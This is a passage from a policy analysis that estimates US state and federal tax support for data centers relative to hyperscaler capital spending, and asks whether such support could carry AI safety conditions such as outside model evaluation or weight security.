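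### Conditions that cover the whole company

Support for one campus may come with a condition that affects every campus the company uses. Suppose a state asks a developer to protect its model weights against the most capable thieves, at a cost of $100 million per campus. If the developer keeps copies at ten campuses, it would have to spend $1 billion, and it would refuse to do that for one exemption worth $420 million. It would accept a condition that covered only the campus in that state, but a thief could then steal the same weights from any of the other nine. The developer could also avoid a rule for models trained at the supported campus by training them elsewhere and using that campus to answer users' requests.

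Outside evaluation is a better condition for a single state to attach to its support. Evaluators test the model itself, so the cost depends little on how many campuses the developer has, and the results apply wherever the model runs.

If many states set the same company-wide condition, the developer would need to meet it only once to keep its support everywhere. If no state offered the exemption unconditionally, a developer with eight campuses like the one in the example would stand to lose $3.36 billion, slightly more than the six-month delay would cost. By attaching the condition to federal expensing, Congress could achieve something similar without an agreement among states.

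## How large public support is beside private capital spending

The four hyperscalers expect their 2026 capital spending, the money they put into long-lived assets, to reach $720 billion to $740 billion. Public support for American data centers is worth roughly 3% of that, and defensible estimates run from about 1% to 6.5%. The range is wide because many states do not publish what their tax breaks cost, and because the largest federal tax break saves companies far more cash in its first year than it is worth in the long run.

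### Private capital spending

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the companies' October guidance on capital spending. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. Together they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

These totals are worldwide and include spending on things other than AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter. Alphabet's spending was more concentrated on computing. The vast majority went to technical infrastructure, and about 65% of that bought servers and networking equipment. Epoch AI estimates that hardware makes up a similar share, 68%, of the cost of a typical AI site.

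Adding labs' spending commitments to cloud companies' capital spending would count many data centers twice. When Anthropic pays Amazon for computing at New Carlisle, for example, it helps Amazon recover money already included in Amazon's capital spending. It is safer to count each data center once, under whoever buys the building and the chips. By that rule, OpenAI and Anthropic add very little because they own little hardware, while Oracle, SpaceXAI, neoclouds such as CoreWeave, and investors who build for hyperscalers do add something. Meta, for example, will contribute a fifth of the $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas and then lease them, leaving others to pay about $33 billion.

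Long-term commitments do not belong in a yearly total either. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Some of that money will become Alphabet's own capital spending in later years, and some will repay its landlords for their capital spending. The estimate below therefore starts with the four hyperscalers, then adds an assumed $150 billion a year for all other builders to show how the result would change.

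### What states give up

A sales-tax exemption waives only the tax a state would otherwise have charged, so it cannot be worth more than the tax rate multiplied by the price of the taxable equipment. In Indiana, where the rate is 7%, a company saves at most $7 on every $100 of servers. If hardware is 68% of the cost of a site, the exemption saves at most about 4.8% of the total. A longer exemption does not raise the percentage. Amazon's 50-year exemption in Indiana will cover many generations of servers, but Amazon will have to buy each generation to save the 7%.

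Some states also exempt electricity, but this saves developers less. Suppose a campus in Texas draws a gigawatt all year and pays 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its electricity would cost about $530 million, and exempting it from the state's 6.25% sales tax would save about $33 million. Exempting $30 billion of hardware at the same rate would save nearly $1.9 billion.

Virginia publishes enough data to check the ceiling against real purchases. According to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), data center operators invested $48.6 billion in the state in fiscal year 2025. They spent $33.2 billion of this on exempt equipment and software and saved $1.94 billion in tax, which is 5.9% of the exempt purchases and 4.0% of their total investment. The department had previously reported that operators saved $904 million on $15.6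 billion of exempt purchases two years earlier, or 5.8%. The savings of 5.8% and 5.9% are just under Northern Virginia's combined tax rate of 6%. The operators supplied the figures and nobody checked them independently, but the true saving could hardly be much larger.

Bloomberg Tax's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking* gives a lower figure of $1.6 billion for the same year, presumably because it leaves out local governments' share of the tax. The higher figure is the better measure of leverage because a company that lost the exemption would owe both the state and local shares.

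The figure for Texas is less certain. *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026) cites the state comptroller's projections that Texas is forgoing at least $1.3 billion this year, up from about $1 billion in fiscal 2025. At the state's 6.25% sales tax rate, $1.3 billion implies exempt purchases of about $21 billion. That looks too low for a state that is about to overtake Virginia as the largest market, and where one campus, in Abilene, accounts for $47 billion over several years. The comptroller's office seems to agree. Its chief revenue estimator told senators in July that the next estimate would be "significantly higher" because the office had approved 59 more certifications this year and expected about ten a month from then on (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

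Georgia's budget office made the largest correction. In May 2025 it expected the state to waive about $327 million in fiscal 2026, and eight months later it raised the figure to $2.5 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026). The total covers two exemption programs and includes local losses. Good Jobs First, which tracks subsidies, puts the local part at $1.1 billion in a 2026 report summarized by AutoInformed, leaving about $1.4 billion for the state. Bloomberg Tax gives a much smaller figure for 2026, $625 million, which matches an estimate from the Georgia Governor's Office of Planning and Budget that covers only state tax and only one of the two programs.

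Tax exemptions cost Ohio $555 million in 2024 and $1.6 billion in 2025, according to Good Jobs First. The original estimate for 2025 was $136 million, WPSU reported. Indiana has given up $825 million since 2019, most of it very recently. Smith and Bonilla Muñiz found that Amazon's exemptions in Indiana rose from $50.5 million in 2024 to $561 million in 2025. At a 7% tax rate, Amazon would have bought about $8 billion of equipment and power in 2025.

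| Item | Year | Amount | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | 2026 | $720–740 billion | Worldwide, all purposes, company guidance | Fitzgerald |
| Virginia | Fiscal 2025 | $1.94 billion | State and local sales tax, reported by operators | Virginia Department of Taxation |
| Texas | 2026 | At least $1.3 billion | State sales tax, projection | Cobler and Mahajan |
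| Georgia | Fiscal 2026 | $2.5 billion | State and local sales tax, two programs, projection | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| Ohio | 2025 | $1.6 billion | Sales tax, with no split between state and counties | AutoInformed |
| Indiana | 2025 | $0.56 billion | State sales and use tax, Amazon only | Smith and Bonilla Muñiz |
| Five states together | 2025–26 | $7.9 billion | Mixed, as above | Sum of the rows |

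Nearly all the forecasts that states have had to correct were too low. Legislators wrote most of these exemptions before the AI boom and put no limit on the total, so the cost rises with every chip a company buys. Pennsylvania once capped its program at $5 million a year and required companies to pay the tax and then claim a refund, so officials knew exactly what the program cost. In 2021 the state replaced it with an uncapped exemption. It now expects to lose nearly $1.9 billion over seven years but has no direct way to track the losses. When WPSU asked about this, the revenue department pointed to Ohio's reports, though Ohio's own estimate was far off.

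Good Jobs First found that 14 states with tax exemptions do not publish comprehensive figures for how much revenue they lose each year. In Wisconsin, the cost became public only because a state senator asked for it. Legislative staff estimated that four planned projects would cost the state $1.5 billion during construction and $269 million a year afterwards.

Indiana's agencies argue that a tax exemption is no loss to the state if the project would not have come without it. That matters for the state's budget but much less for leverage, because the company saves the same tax whether or not the exemption drew the project there, and it would risk losing that saving by refusing a condition.

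### Local property tax

Property-tax relief is even harder to total, because cities and counties negotiate it separately. The Texas Tribune's *Texas cities and counties forgo $1 billion in local taxes* (2026) found 53 agreements covering 34 data centers, worth at least $1 billion over their lifetimes. Some run for decades, so the yearly cost is far smaller than that of the state exemption. The newspaper thinks it missed some deals because data center companies often sign under shell company names, and many local governments left out the value of their agreements.

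A newer study by TXP, an economics firm in Austin, suggests it missed a great deal. TXP expects that by 2028 data centers in Texas will pay $5.1 billion a year in taxes and local agreements will waive billions more each year, according to HPPR's *Study* (2026). TXP estimated each site's taxable value from its likely electricity use and included sites still under construction. Texans for Economic Liberty, which commissioned the study, wants lawmakers to weigh the industry's benefits, but that gives TXP no obvious reason to exaggerate the tax breaks.

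Property-tax relief can be worth more than the sales-tax exemption for a single site. El Paso's city and county agreed to forgive 80% of Meta's property tax for 35 years, which they valued at $550 million when Meta planned to invest $1.5 billion. If that relief is spread evenly over the 35 years and discounted at 8% a year, it is worth about $183 million today, or 12% of the $1.5 billion. Meta has since raised its planned investment to more than $10 billion, so the relief will grow. Few other deals seem to be this large, as El Paso accounts for more than half of all the relief the Tribune found.

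### Federal expensing

The largest sums at issue come from federal tax rules. The 2025 tax law made full first-year expensing permanent. Without expensing, companies would normally deduct the price of servers on a five-year schedule, which runs into a sixth tax year because the first counts as a half-year.

The example below takes $1 billion of servers, the 21% federal tax rate and a company with enough taxable profit to use every deduction.

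| Tax year | Ordinary deduction | Tax saved on the ordinary schedule | Tax saved with expensing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 million | $42.0 million | $210 million | +$168.0 million |
| 2 | $320 million | $67.2 million | 0 | −$67.2 million |
| 3 | $192 million | $40.3 million | 0 | −$40.3 million |
| 4 | $115.2 million | $24.2 million | 0 | −$24.2 million |
| 5 | $115.2 million | $24.2 million | 0 | −$24.2 million |
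| 6 | $57.6 million | $12.1 million | 0 | −$12.1 million |
| Total | $1 billion | $210 million | $210 million | 0 |

Expensing leaves the company with an extra $168 million in the first year, or 17% of the servers' price. The company pays all of it back in higher taxes over the next five years, so its gain is the use of the money in the meantime. At a discount rate of 8%, the later payments have a present value of $142 million, so expensing is worth $26 million, or 2.6% of the price. It would be worth 1.4% of the price at a discount rate of 4%, and 3.6% at 12%.

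Wamhoff and Gardner (2026) point out in *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes* that a company that keeps investing can put off the tax for a very long time, as if it had an interest-free loan from the government. That is true of its total tax bill, because new purchases postpone more tax as earlier deferrals end. Relative to spending, though, the benefit is still only 2.6% of each purchase.

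By this arithmetic, headline figures are much larger than the lasting gain. Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) reported that tech companies deducted $152 billion through this provision in 2022. At a 21% tax rate, that deduction cuts tax by about $32 billion. If all the equipment would otherwise have been deducted on the five-year schedule, the lasting gain was about $4 billion.

The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group critical of corporate tax breaks, produced the most widely quoted totals. In February, Gardner (2026) calculated in *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes* that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla earned $315 billion in US profits in 2025 and paid 4.9% of that in federal income tax. At the full 21% rate, they would have paid $51 billion more.

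That gap includes every tax break the four companies used. By Wamhoff and Gardner's count, $15.3 billion came from writing off investments faster than they wear out. Another $13.8 billion came from research deductions, which were in effect retroactive because the 2025 law let companies catch up on deductions that an earlier law had delayed. Stock options saved the companies $9.7 billion, the research credit $8.8 billion, and a lower rate on certain export income more than $4.5 billion. Together, these tax breaks slightly exceed the $51 billion gap because other rules raised the companies' taxes. The $15.3 billion includes tax savings on Tesla's factories and Amazon's warehouses as well as on data centers.

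ITEP's later report, *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026), covers a different group. The four hyperscalers account for $68.2 billion of the $83 billion, and the bank JPMorgan Chase and the chip designer Nvidia account for the rest. Groz (2026) reports that faster write-offs saved Microsoft close to $12 billion. Adding that to the $15.3 billion gives about $27 billion for the hyperscalers and Tesla in 2025. This is still one year's cash savings. If companies kept the same proportion of it as in the example above, the lasting value would be around $4 billion.

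### Federal energy loans

Governments often announce loans by the amount they lend. This exaggerates the support even more, because the borrower has to repay that amount and benefits only from the interest it saves.

Suppose a federal agency lends a power company $1 billion for ten years at 5%, when private lenders would charge 7%. The company saves $20 million in the first year. If it repays the whole sum at the end, its savings over ten years are worth about $140 million today. If it repays in equal yearly installments, its debt shrinks each year, so its savings are worth only about $90 million today. A $50 billion program on these terms would give borrowers support worth $4.5 billion to $7 billion in total over the life of the loans.

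A guarantee similarly lowers the rate that private lenders charge. The method fails when private lenders would refuse to lend at any reasonable rate, as they might for a first-of-a-kind reactor, because there is no market rate to compare with. The loan may then be worth as much to the borrower as the whole project.

### The overall ratio

The three estimates below use $730 billion of capital spending, the midpoint of the October guidance, and assume that 68% of it goes to equipment. The low case counts only the sales tax breaks that the five states have disclosed. It excludes expensing, which some economists regard as ordinary tax treatment rather than public support.

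The middle case raises the state total to $12 billion to allow for Texas's likely underestimate and for states that publish little or nothing. It also adds expensing and assumes that three-quarters of the equipment is in the United States. Both assumptions are rough. In the high case, all the equipment is in the United States and every state waives a 7% tax on it.

| Case | Lasting value | Share of capital spending | Share if expensing counts as first-year cash |
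|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $7.9 billion | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Middle | $22 billion | 3.0% | 10% |
| High | $48 billion | 6.5% | 16% |

The last column shows how people can start from the same tax code and reach figures that differ by a factor of three. It also overstates the cash companies have in hand, because it leaves out the higher tax they now pay on equipment they expensed in earlier years.

At the middle estimate, public support is $22 billion a year, or about 11 days of the four companies' capital spending. That would still pay hundreds of times over for a year of outside evaluation of one developer's models, which cost $30 million in the earlier worked example. But a company that refuses a government's condition loses only its own share of the support that government controls.

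Other adjustments change the middle ratio less than might be expected. If Oracle, the neoclouds and the remaining builders spent another $150 billion and expensed their equipment in the same way, the ratio would fall to 2.7%. Allowing for federal tax on the state savings would also lower the middle ratio, to 2.6%. A company can deduct the sales tax it pays on a server as part of the server's price, so a profitable company gains only about 79 cents from each dollar a state waives.

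Comparing American support with worldwide spending understates the share. Measured only against the three-quarters of spending that the middle case places in the United States, support would be 4.0%. The state figures also lag behind the spending. The tax that operators saved in Virginia grew by half between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, so this year's losses are probably well above those in the table. On the other hand, some of the state support goes to companies other than the hyperscalers. In Virginia, 56 operators reported a tax benefit in fiscal 2025.

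All three cases exclude property-tax relief, which neither Texas nor Indiana tracks centrally. Each $7.3 billion a year of such relief would add one percentage point to the ratio of public support to private capital spending. The cases also exclude land and faster approvals, whose value depends mainly on the time they save.

### Which support could carry conditions

Expensing makes up almost half of the middle estimate, but only Congress could attach a condition to it. If Congress made expensing of AI servers depend on a safety condition, a company that refused would return to the ordinary depreciation schedule and lose a benefit worth 2.6% of the equipment's price. For Alphabet that might be $2.5 billion a year, assuming again that three-quarters of its equipment is in the United States. This is enough to pay for serious security or testing. The federal minimum tax on large corporations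 would not weaken the threat much, because Congress wrote exceptions into it for accelerated depreciation.

Congress could also attach conditions to the research tax breaks in ITEP's totals. These tax breaks may suit the purpose better, because developing a model is research wherever the computers are. Meta gained $12.6 billion from them in 2025, according to Groz, though part of that was the one-time catch-up.

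States can no longer attach conditions to much of the support they give. Ohio signed an agreement with Amazon in 2014 that could last until 2055. The state first expected it to cost $77 million, but an analyst at Policy Matters Ohio, a group that opposes the subsidies, told Bloomberg Tax that it could cost 20 times as much. States could more easily attach new conditions to exemptions that companies have not yet received. In Texas, these are the ten or so new certifications each month. In Virginia, operators can extend their exemptions from 2035 to 2040 or 2050 if they meet higher targets for investment and jobs, according to Holland & Knight (2026), and the legislature could add another requirement. If half of the $12 billion in the middle case came from exemptions that states could still change, that half would equal 0.8% of the hyperscalers' capital spending.

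The design of an exemption also affects how much leverage it gives a state. Most data center equipment that qualifies for one of Georgia's two programs would also qualify for the other, so if the state put a condition on only one, companies could claim the other. Texas lets companies use the exemption immediately and gives them five years to meet its requirements, so the state finds out late whether they have complied. Pennsylvania's old refund program would suit a safety condition better, because the state would hold the money until the company showed that it had complied.

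Local abatements and federal loans are the easiest to tailor because officials negotiate them one at a time. El Paso could have asked Meta for more than the 50 jobs it accepted. A federal lender could write security requirements into a loan contract without a new tax law, if its existing legal authority allowed it. But energy loans usually go to power companies, so the lender would be making a utility responsible for what a developer does with the electricity.

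## Whether tax breaks decide where data centers are built

A state that adds a condition to its tax exemption risks losing companies that reject the condition. How many it could lose depends on the but-for share, the part of supported investment that would not have happened in that state without the support. Researchers working for Georgia put this share at 90% in 2022 and 30% in 2025. If Georgia withdrew the exemption, it would lose almost all of the data centers it supports under the first estimate, but keep most of them under the second.

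### Why the share is hard to estimate

The but-for share, meaning the share of data center development that would not have happened without a tax exemption, can only be estimated because nobody can observe the same state both with and without the exemption. Researchers can ask companies why they chose a location, but companies have an interest in crediting the tax break. Researchers can also compare places with and without tax breaks, but those places usually differ in other ways that matter more to a data center than the tax break.

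Access to electricity matters most in deciding where data centers are built. Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, explain that operators first rule out places without enough electricity, fiber-optic cable, suitable land or, for some cooling systems, water. They compare costs and tax breaks only among the places that remain. A hyperscale campus needs 100 to 500 megawatts of steady power, so it usually has to be near transmission lines of at least 345 kilovolts. Of the roughly 3,040 counties in the study that had no large data center, only 868 had a substation at that voltage or higher. A county without one may wait years for its utility to build it, and a sales-tax exemption doesn't shorten the wait.

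*Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd 2025), the later of the two Georgia studies, describes a similar process. Companies first rule out regions prone to hurricanes, floods or earthquakes, then look at roads, utilities, fiber and above all electricity, which makes up about three-quarters of a typical data center's operating expenses. They usually consider subsidies last, once they have a short list of sites. Industry sources told Georgia's researchers that a tax break might not "seal the deal" but that the lack of one could "kill the deal".

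A tax break can settle the choice between two good sites even if it is a small part of the cost, but its effect then depends on what the other site offers. All five states that border Georgia have some kind of data center exemption, as do most other states, so researchers have few places without one to use as a comparison.

Data centers also tend to go to places that are already growing, so existing growth can be mistaken for an effect of the data centers or of policies associated with them. In the counties that Bahar and Wright studied, private employment grew by 13.6% between 2003 and 2007, before the first large data center arrived, compared with 7.8% in other counties. A simple regression suggested that data centers raised local employment by 15%. When the researchers instead compared each county with a blend of counties that had been growing in the same way, the estimate fell to about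 4%. A study of tax breaks could similarly overstate their effect if states adopt them when their data center industry is already growing rapidly.

Officials who negotiate with a company know even less than researchers do. Bahar and Wright note that operators often use shell companies and nondisclosure agreements when planning sites. A county may not know which company it is bargaining with, let alone where else that company is looking.

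### Where the 90% figure came from

Georgia's 2022 study took its 90% figure from Virginia. Georgia's exemption was only four years old, and so few companies had used it that the state could not release their tax data. The researchers instead used *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), a report by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the investigative arm of Virginia's legislature. A research center at the University of Virginia did the analysis for JLARC.

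The analysts estimated that the exemption had saved data centers about $400 million between fiscal 2010 and 2017, which they put at 21% of those data centers' operating costs over 20 years. They then used a scale developed by the economist Timothy Bartik to estimate the share of activity that an incentive induces, based on its size relative to a company's costs. For the Virginia exemption, the result was "up to 90 percent". JLARC warned that this calculation ignored every factor in a company's choice of site except costs.

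The 21% is hard to accept as a measure of how much the exemption matters. At Northern Virginia's 6% tax rate, an exemption cannot save a company more than 6% of any total that includes the exempt equipment, so the operating costs in the calculation must leave out most of that equipment. Elsewhere in the same report, JLARC puts the exemption at $33 per $1,000 of capital investment, or 3.3%. Applying Bartik's scale to a figure near 3% would presumably have produced a much smaller but-for share.

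"Up to 90 percent" is an upper limit, but JLARC assumed exactly 90% when it estimated the exemption's benefits. Georgia's researchers made the same assumption, although their state's industry was younger. Using the 90% figure, JLARC calculated that Virginia got back 72 cents in revenue for every dollar of tax it waived. If only 30% of the investment had depended on the exemption, Virginia would have got back about 24 cents.

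JLARC also found that investment rose after Virginia opened the exemption to tenants of colocation data centers, which rent space to other companies, and again after it extended the exemption to 2035. But demand for cloud computing was growing too, and JLARC called the pattern only suggestive. Data centers that used the exemption accounted for about 72% of the investment announced. The rest came from operators that did not use it, some of which may have been too small to qualify.

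JLARC has since compared Virginia's incentives again, and one of its studies ranked the data center exemption second best, according to Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd* (2026). This ranking also depends on how much of the industry's activity the auditors credit to the exemption.

### Georgia's second estimate

By 2025, Justice and Shepherd had much better data. Georgia's revenue department gave them information on 34 data centers that had used the exemption or applied for it. Aterio, a real estate data firm, supplied a list of data centers in all 50 states, including those under construction or only announced.

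They used these data to build a fixed-effects regression, a statistical model that compares each place with itself over time and so removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as a region's earthquake risk. The model also accounts for changes in commercial and industrial electricity prices, the local supply of labor, wages in data processing, and competing exemptions in surrounding states. They attributed 30% of Georgia's data center activity to the exemption, which means that the other 70% would probably have come anyway.

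Unlike JLARC's figure, this estimate is based on where companies built or planned to build, but it is still quite uncertain. Justice and Shepherd published no table of regression results and no margin of error, so a reader cannot tell whether the data would fit 10% or 50% nearly as well. They measured data center activity by employment, which they estimated from each building's floor area. Employment is a poor measure of an industry that spends billions of dollars on equipment and hires few people. The controls they list include the price of electricity but not how soon a utility can deliver it, which may matter more to a large campus. They considered other methods of isolating the exemption's effect but judged their data too limited.

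The 30% estimate is too high if states tended to adopt exemptions when data centers were already on their way. It could also be too low, because a model based on floor area will miss part of the exemption's effect if the exemption mainly attracts campuses that pack a lot of expensive equipment into each building.

The difference between the two Georgia studies also doesn't show how much the share has changed, because nobody measured it in Georgia in 2022. Justice and Shepherd give two reasons it may have fallen. More states now compete for the same projects, so one state's exemption stands out less. And once experienced construction crews and suppliers are established in a market such as Atlanta, it attracts further projects on its own.

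### Evidence from other research

In a 2018 review of research on incentives, Bartik concluded that a typical incentive changes the decisions of 2% to 25% of the companies that receive it. That range is far below the figure JLARC took from his scale. His review covers many industries, and data centers may respond more than most because they buy so much taxable equipment. Georgia's 30% is only slightly above his range, so the two are easy to reconcile.

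| Source | But-for share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bartik, 2018 | 2–25% | Review of research on typical incentives in many industries |
| JLARC, 2019 | Up to 90% | Size of Virginia's exemption relative to operating costs |
| Georgia's first study, 2022 | 90% | Assumption taken from JLARC |
| Justice and Shepherd, 2025 | 30% | Regression using data centers in all 50 states |

Bahar and Wright studied how data centers affect local jobs, and they acknowledge that their paper cannot show whether the data centers would have been built in the same places without tax breaks. They did find that state incentives equaled about 2% of private investment in the median county with hyperscale data centers and 62% in the median county with colocation data centers. They took this as a sign that hyperscalers choose sites mostly for power and fiber, while tax breaks may matter more to colocation companies and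 smaller operators.

Colocation companies cannot really save 62%, because no state's sales tax is anywhere near that high. The figure probably results from how Bahar and Wright calculated it. They divided each state's total subsidy among the counties in their sample and estimated private investment from floor area. The 2% was calculated the same way, but a sales-tax exemption could at least save that much.

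### What companies and officials say

Companies give tax breaks much more credit than Bartik or the later Georgia study does. All the data center representatives whom JLARC interviewed said the exemption had decided their choice between sites with similar costs. George Mason University's *Data Center Academic Report* (2022) cites industry experts and observers who believed that many developers would stop considering Virginia without it. Some companies plan investments 20 years ahead and were already worried that the exemption would end in 2035. In December 2026, Indiana's agencies reported that large projects would not come to the state without its exemption, but they relied on what the companies that benefit told them.

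JLARC's interviews show that such claims can be unreliable. Virginia had changed its corporate income tax formula for some data centers, and representatives said the change had been instrumental in attracting large investments. But no data center had yet used the new formula, and JLARC's analysts expected it to save the industry a total of only $1.2 million over seven years. A saving that small could hardly have decided where to build a data center costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

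Individual contests between states are better evidence for the companies' account. In 2009, Apple was choosing between North Carolina and Virginia for a $1 billion data center. According to Justice and Shepherd, when Apple seemed to favor Virginia, North Carolina's legislature quickly passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over three decades, and Apple built in North Carolina. Apple might have done so anyway, but the saving was large enough to make the companies' account believable in this case.

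### What happens when governments refuse or remove tax breaks

Companies' decisions when they don't get a tax break are better evidence of its importance than their statements about it. In October 2026, Digital Realty, one of the largest colocation companies, accepted a site in Kokomo, Indiana, without local tax abatements. This suggests that the local abatements were not essential, but it is little evidence about the importance of Indiana's state exemption, which the city does not control.

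Local abatements can be quite small. Justice and Shepherd combined data from four large projects around Atlanta into one representative complex worth $2.28 billion. It would owe $33.6 million a year in property tax, of which local governments would forgive 17.3%, or about $5.8 million. They did not have enough data to estimate how many projects such abatements attract. Other places give up much more. In its 2024 review of the industry, JLARC found that some Virginia localities had greatly reduced their tax rates on computer equipment to attract data centers.

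Florida may eventually provide a good test of how a state exemption affects where companies build. In August 2025, it restricted its exemption to data centers with at least 100 megawatts of computing load. If exemptions decide location, projects below that size should become rarer in Florida and more common in neighboring states, while larger projects continue as before. The result may be hard to interpret if companies enlarge their projects to qualify. It will also provide little evidence about frontier developers, whose campuses are usually well above 100 megawatts and so keep the exemption.

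Other recent changes are weaker tests. Washington State still exempts new facilities, and Ohio's pause on new requests is too recent to have affected what companies have built. Georgia's legislature tried to pause new exemptions in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill.

States have also tried to steer data centers within their borders by offering easier terms in poorer or more rural areas. Virginia halved its 50-job requirement in areas with high unemployment, but by 2019 only one data center using the exemption, Microsoft's in Mecklenburg County, was in such an area. Georgia set lower thresholds for counties with small populations, yet most of its data centers are around Atlanta. The easier terms evidently did not make up for a lack of power, fiber and skilled workers, though a larger tax saving might have done more.

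### What the but-for share means for conditions

The but-for share is the share of supported projects that a state would lose if it withdrew its support entirely. Attaching a condition to the support is milder, because companies can keep the support by meeting the condition. A condition could therefore drive away at most that share of projects.

Suppose ten companies each plan a campus like the one in the earlier worked example, where the exemption saves $420 million. With a but-for share of 30%, seven of them would build in the state even without the exemption. If the state asks for outside evaluations costing $150 million, those seven accept because they still save a net $270 million. The other three accept too, unless another state's offer is worth more than $270 million to them after the cost of moving, so the state loses at most three campuses.

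If the state instead asks for the six-month delay, which would cost each company $3 billion, no company accepts. Seven build anyway and pay the tax, and three go elsewhere or cancel. The state collects $2.94 billion in tax but does not change how anyone trains a model. With a but-for share of 90%, the same demand would drive away nine companies and raise only $420 million.

If an exemption decides the location of only a small share of data centers, a state can more safely add a condition to it, but the exemption is not worth any more to a company. Without safety conditions, the state gets little in return for the exemption, because most of the money goes to companies that would have come anyway. The state therefore has good reason to ask for something else in return.

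If a large share of a state's data center projects would not have come without its tax exemption, the exemption matters, but perhaps only because neighboring states offer the same thing. Georgia might lose many projects to Tennessee or Alabama if it alone ended its exemption. If every state ended its exemption, few companies would cancel their projects because they lost a saving of a few percent, although some might look abroad. The share of projects that depend on an exemption can therefore be high in each of several states but very low for the country as a whole.

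Competition has already weakened the conditions that states impose. Between 2012 and 2016, a third of states lowered the requirements for their data center incentives, according to Justice and Shepherd. Tennessee has since cut its minimum investment for many facilities from $250 million to about $100 million. A state that asked for safety commitments would be adding a condition when some other states have loosened theirs.

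Virginia's experience suggests that a state in a strong position can still ask for more than its rivals. By JLARC's figures, a $150 million data center would create about 24 jobs on average, but in 2019 Virginia required 50 jobs in most places to qualify for its tax break. Most other states required fewer or none. Northern Virginia was nevertheless the largest data center market in the world. Industry representatives complained that the requirement discouraged projects in other parts of the state, where Virginia had fewer advantages.

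None of these estimates deals specifically with frontier developers. Justice and Shepherd expect the average Georgia data center to have a capacity of about 68 megawatts in 2030, while Amazon's New Carlisle campus already has more than 1,000. Few sites can supply that much power, which should make tax breaks less important to frontier developers than to the rest of the industry. But a developer can search the whole country for a training site. If it finds two that can deliver enough power at about the same time, a $420 million exemption could easily determine which one it chooses.

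## Which companies depend on public support

The effect of losing public support depends on a company's finances. A hyperscaler could cover the loss from profits or new borrowing and build much the same data centers. A neocloud might have to delay building, or might be unable to borrow at all. A lab rents most of its computing, so the effect on it would depend largely on whether the companies it rents from could still borrow.

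### Hyperscalers are short of cash but not of credit

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital spending. If it is negative, the company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. In the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at three of the four hyperscalers.

| Company | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 | Recent fundraising |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | $48.1 billion of long-term debt during the quarter |
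| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares during the quarter |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | $37.5 billion of share offerings in October |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | $25 billion of bonds in October |

Amazon reports free cash flow over twelve months, so its figures are easy to misread. Some news reports compared its $42.4 billion outflow for the year to September (Amazon, 2026) with its rivals' quarterly results. The table's quarterly figures for Amazon come from Freedom Bunker's *Amazon Craters As Cash Burn Explodes, Weak Guide* (2026), a repost from the financial blog ZeroHedge. This is a weak source, but Amazon's own reports support its cash flow figure. The twelve-month outflow was $7.6 billion in June, so the latest quarter was $34.8 billion worse than the same quarter of 2025.

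Alphabet looks healthier over a full year, with free cash flow of $19.7 billion for the twelve months to September, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Part of the third-quarter shortfall came from items that can reverse, such as unpaid customer bills and growing inventory. But capital spending alone exceeded cash from operations by 21%, and analysts expect free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

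Meta's cash burn was small, but it was the company's first in over a decade, according to Reuters' *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026). Meta has received much less than the $97.5 billion in that headline. The total includes $60 billion of shares that Meta may sell gradually from 2027, and Meta (2026) warned that this sale might never happen. Another $25 billion comes from forward sales, in which banks sell the shares now and pay Meta later. Only the remaining $12.5 billion, from preferred shares, brings in cash at once.

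Microsoft is the exception, with positive free cash flow. Its capital spending came in $4.8 billion below forecast because outside suppliers delivered data center capacity late, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. Its free cash flow would have been comfortably positive even without the delay.

"Cash-rich" therefore no longer describes the group well. Meta had $82.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, but it also had $80.9 billion of long-term debt. Alphabet sold shares in a quarter when it would once have bought them back. These companies still have very good credit, however. Microsoft has the top rating from both Moody's and S&P, and its October bond sale drew orders for $115 billion, according to unnamed people cited by Smith, Mutua and Barbuscia in *Microsoft's $25 billion blowout bond puts it in AI winners'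 circle*. Microsoft will pay between 4.85% and 6.35% on the fixed-rate notes.

Losing public support would matter little to a borrower like Alphabet. At the middle estimate of 3% of capital spending, support is worth about $6 billion a year to a company that spends $200 billion. Alphabet raised nearly seven times that amount from investors in the third quarter. Borrowing $6 billion at 7% would cost $420 million a year in interest, about 1% of Alphabet's operating income in that quarter.

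The first year would be harder because, without expensing, Alphabet would pay tax sooner. The total cash cost could reach about 10% of its capital spending, or $20 billion. Alphabet could still borrow that much, but its shareholders might object. They have already reacted badly to the spending. Alphabet's shares fell by a record amount the day after its results, erasing nearly $500 billion of market value (Love and Soper, 2026, *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*).

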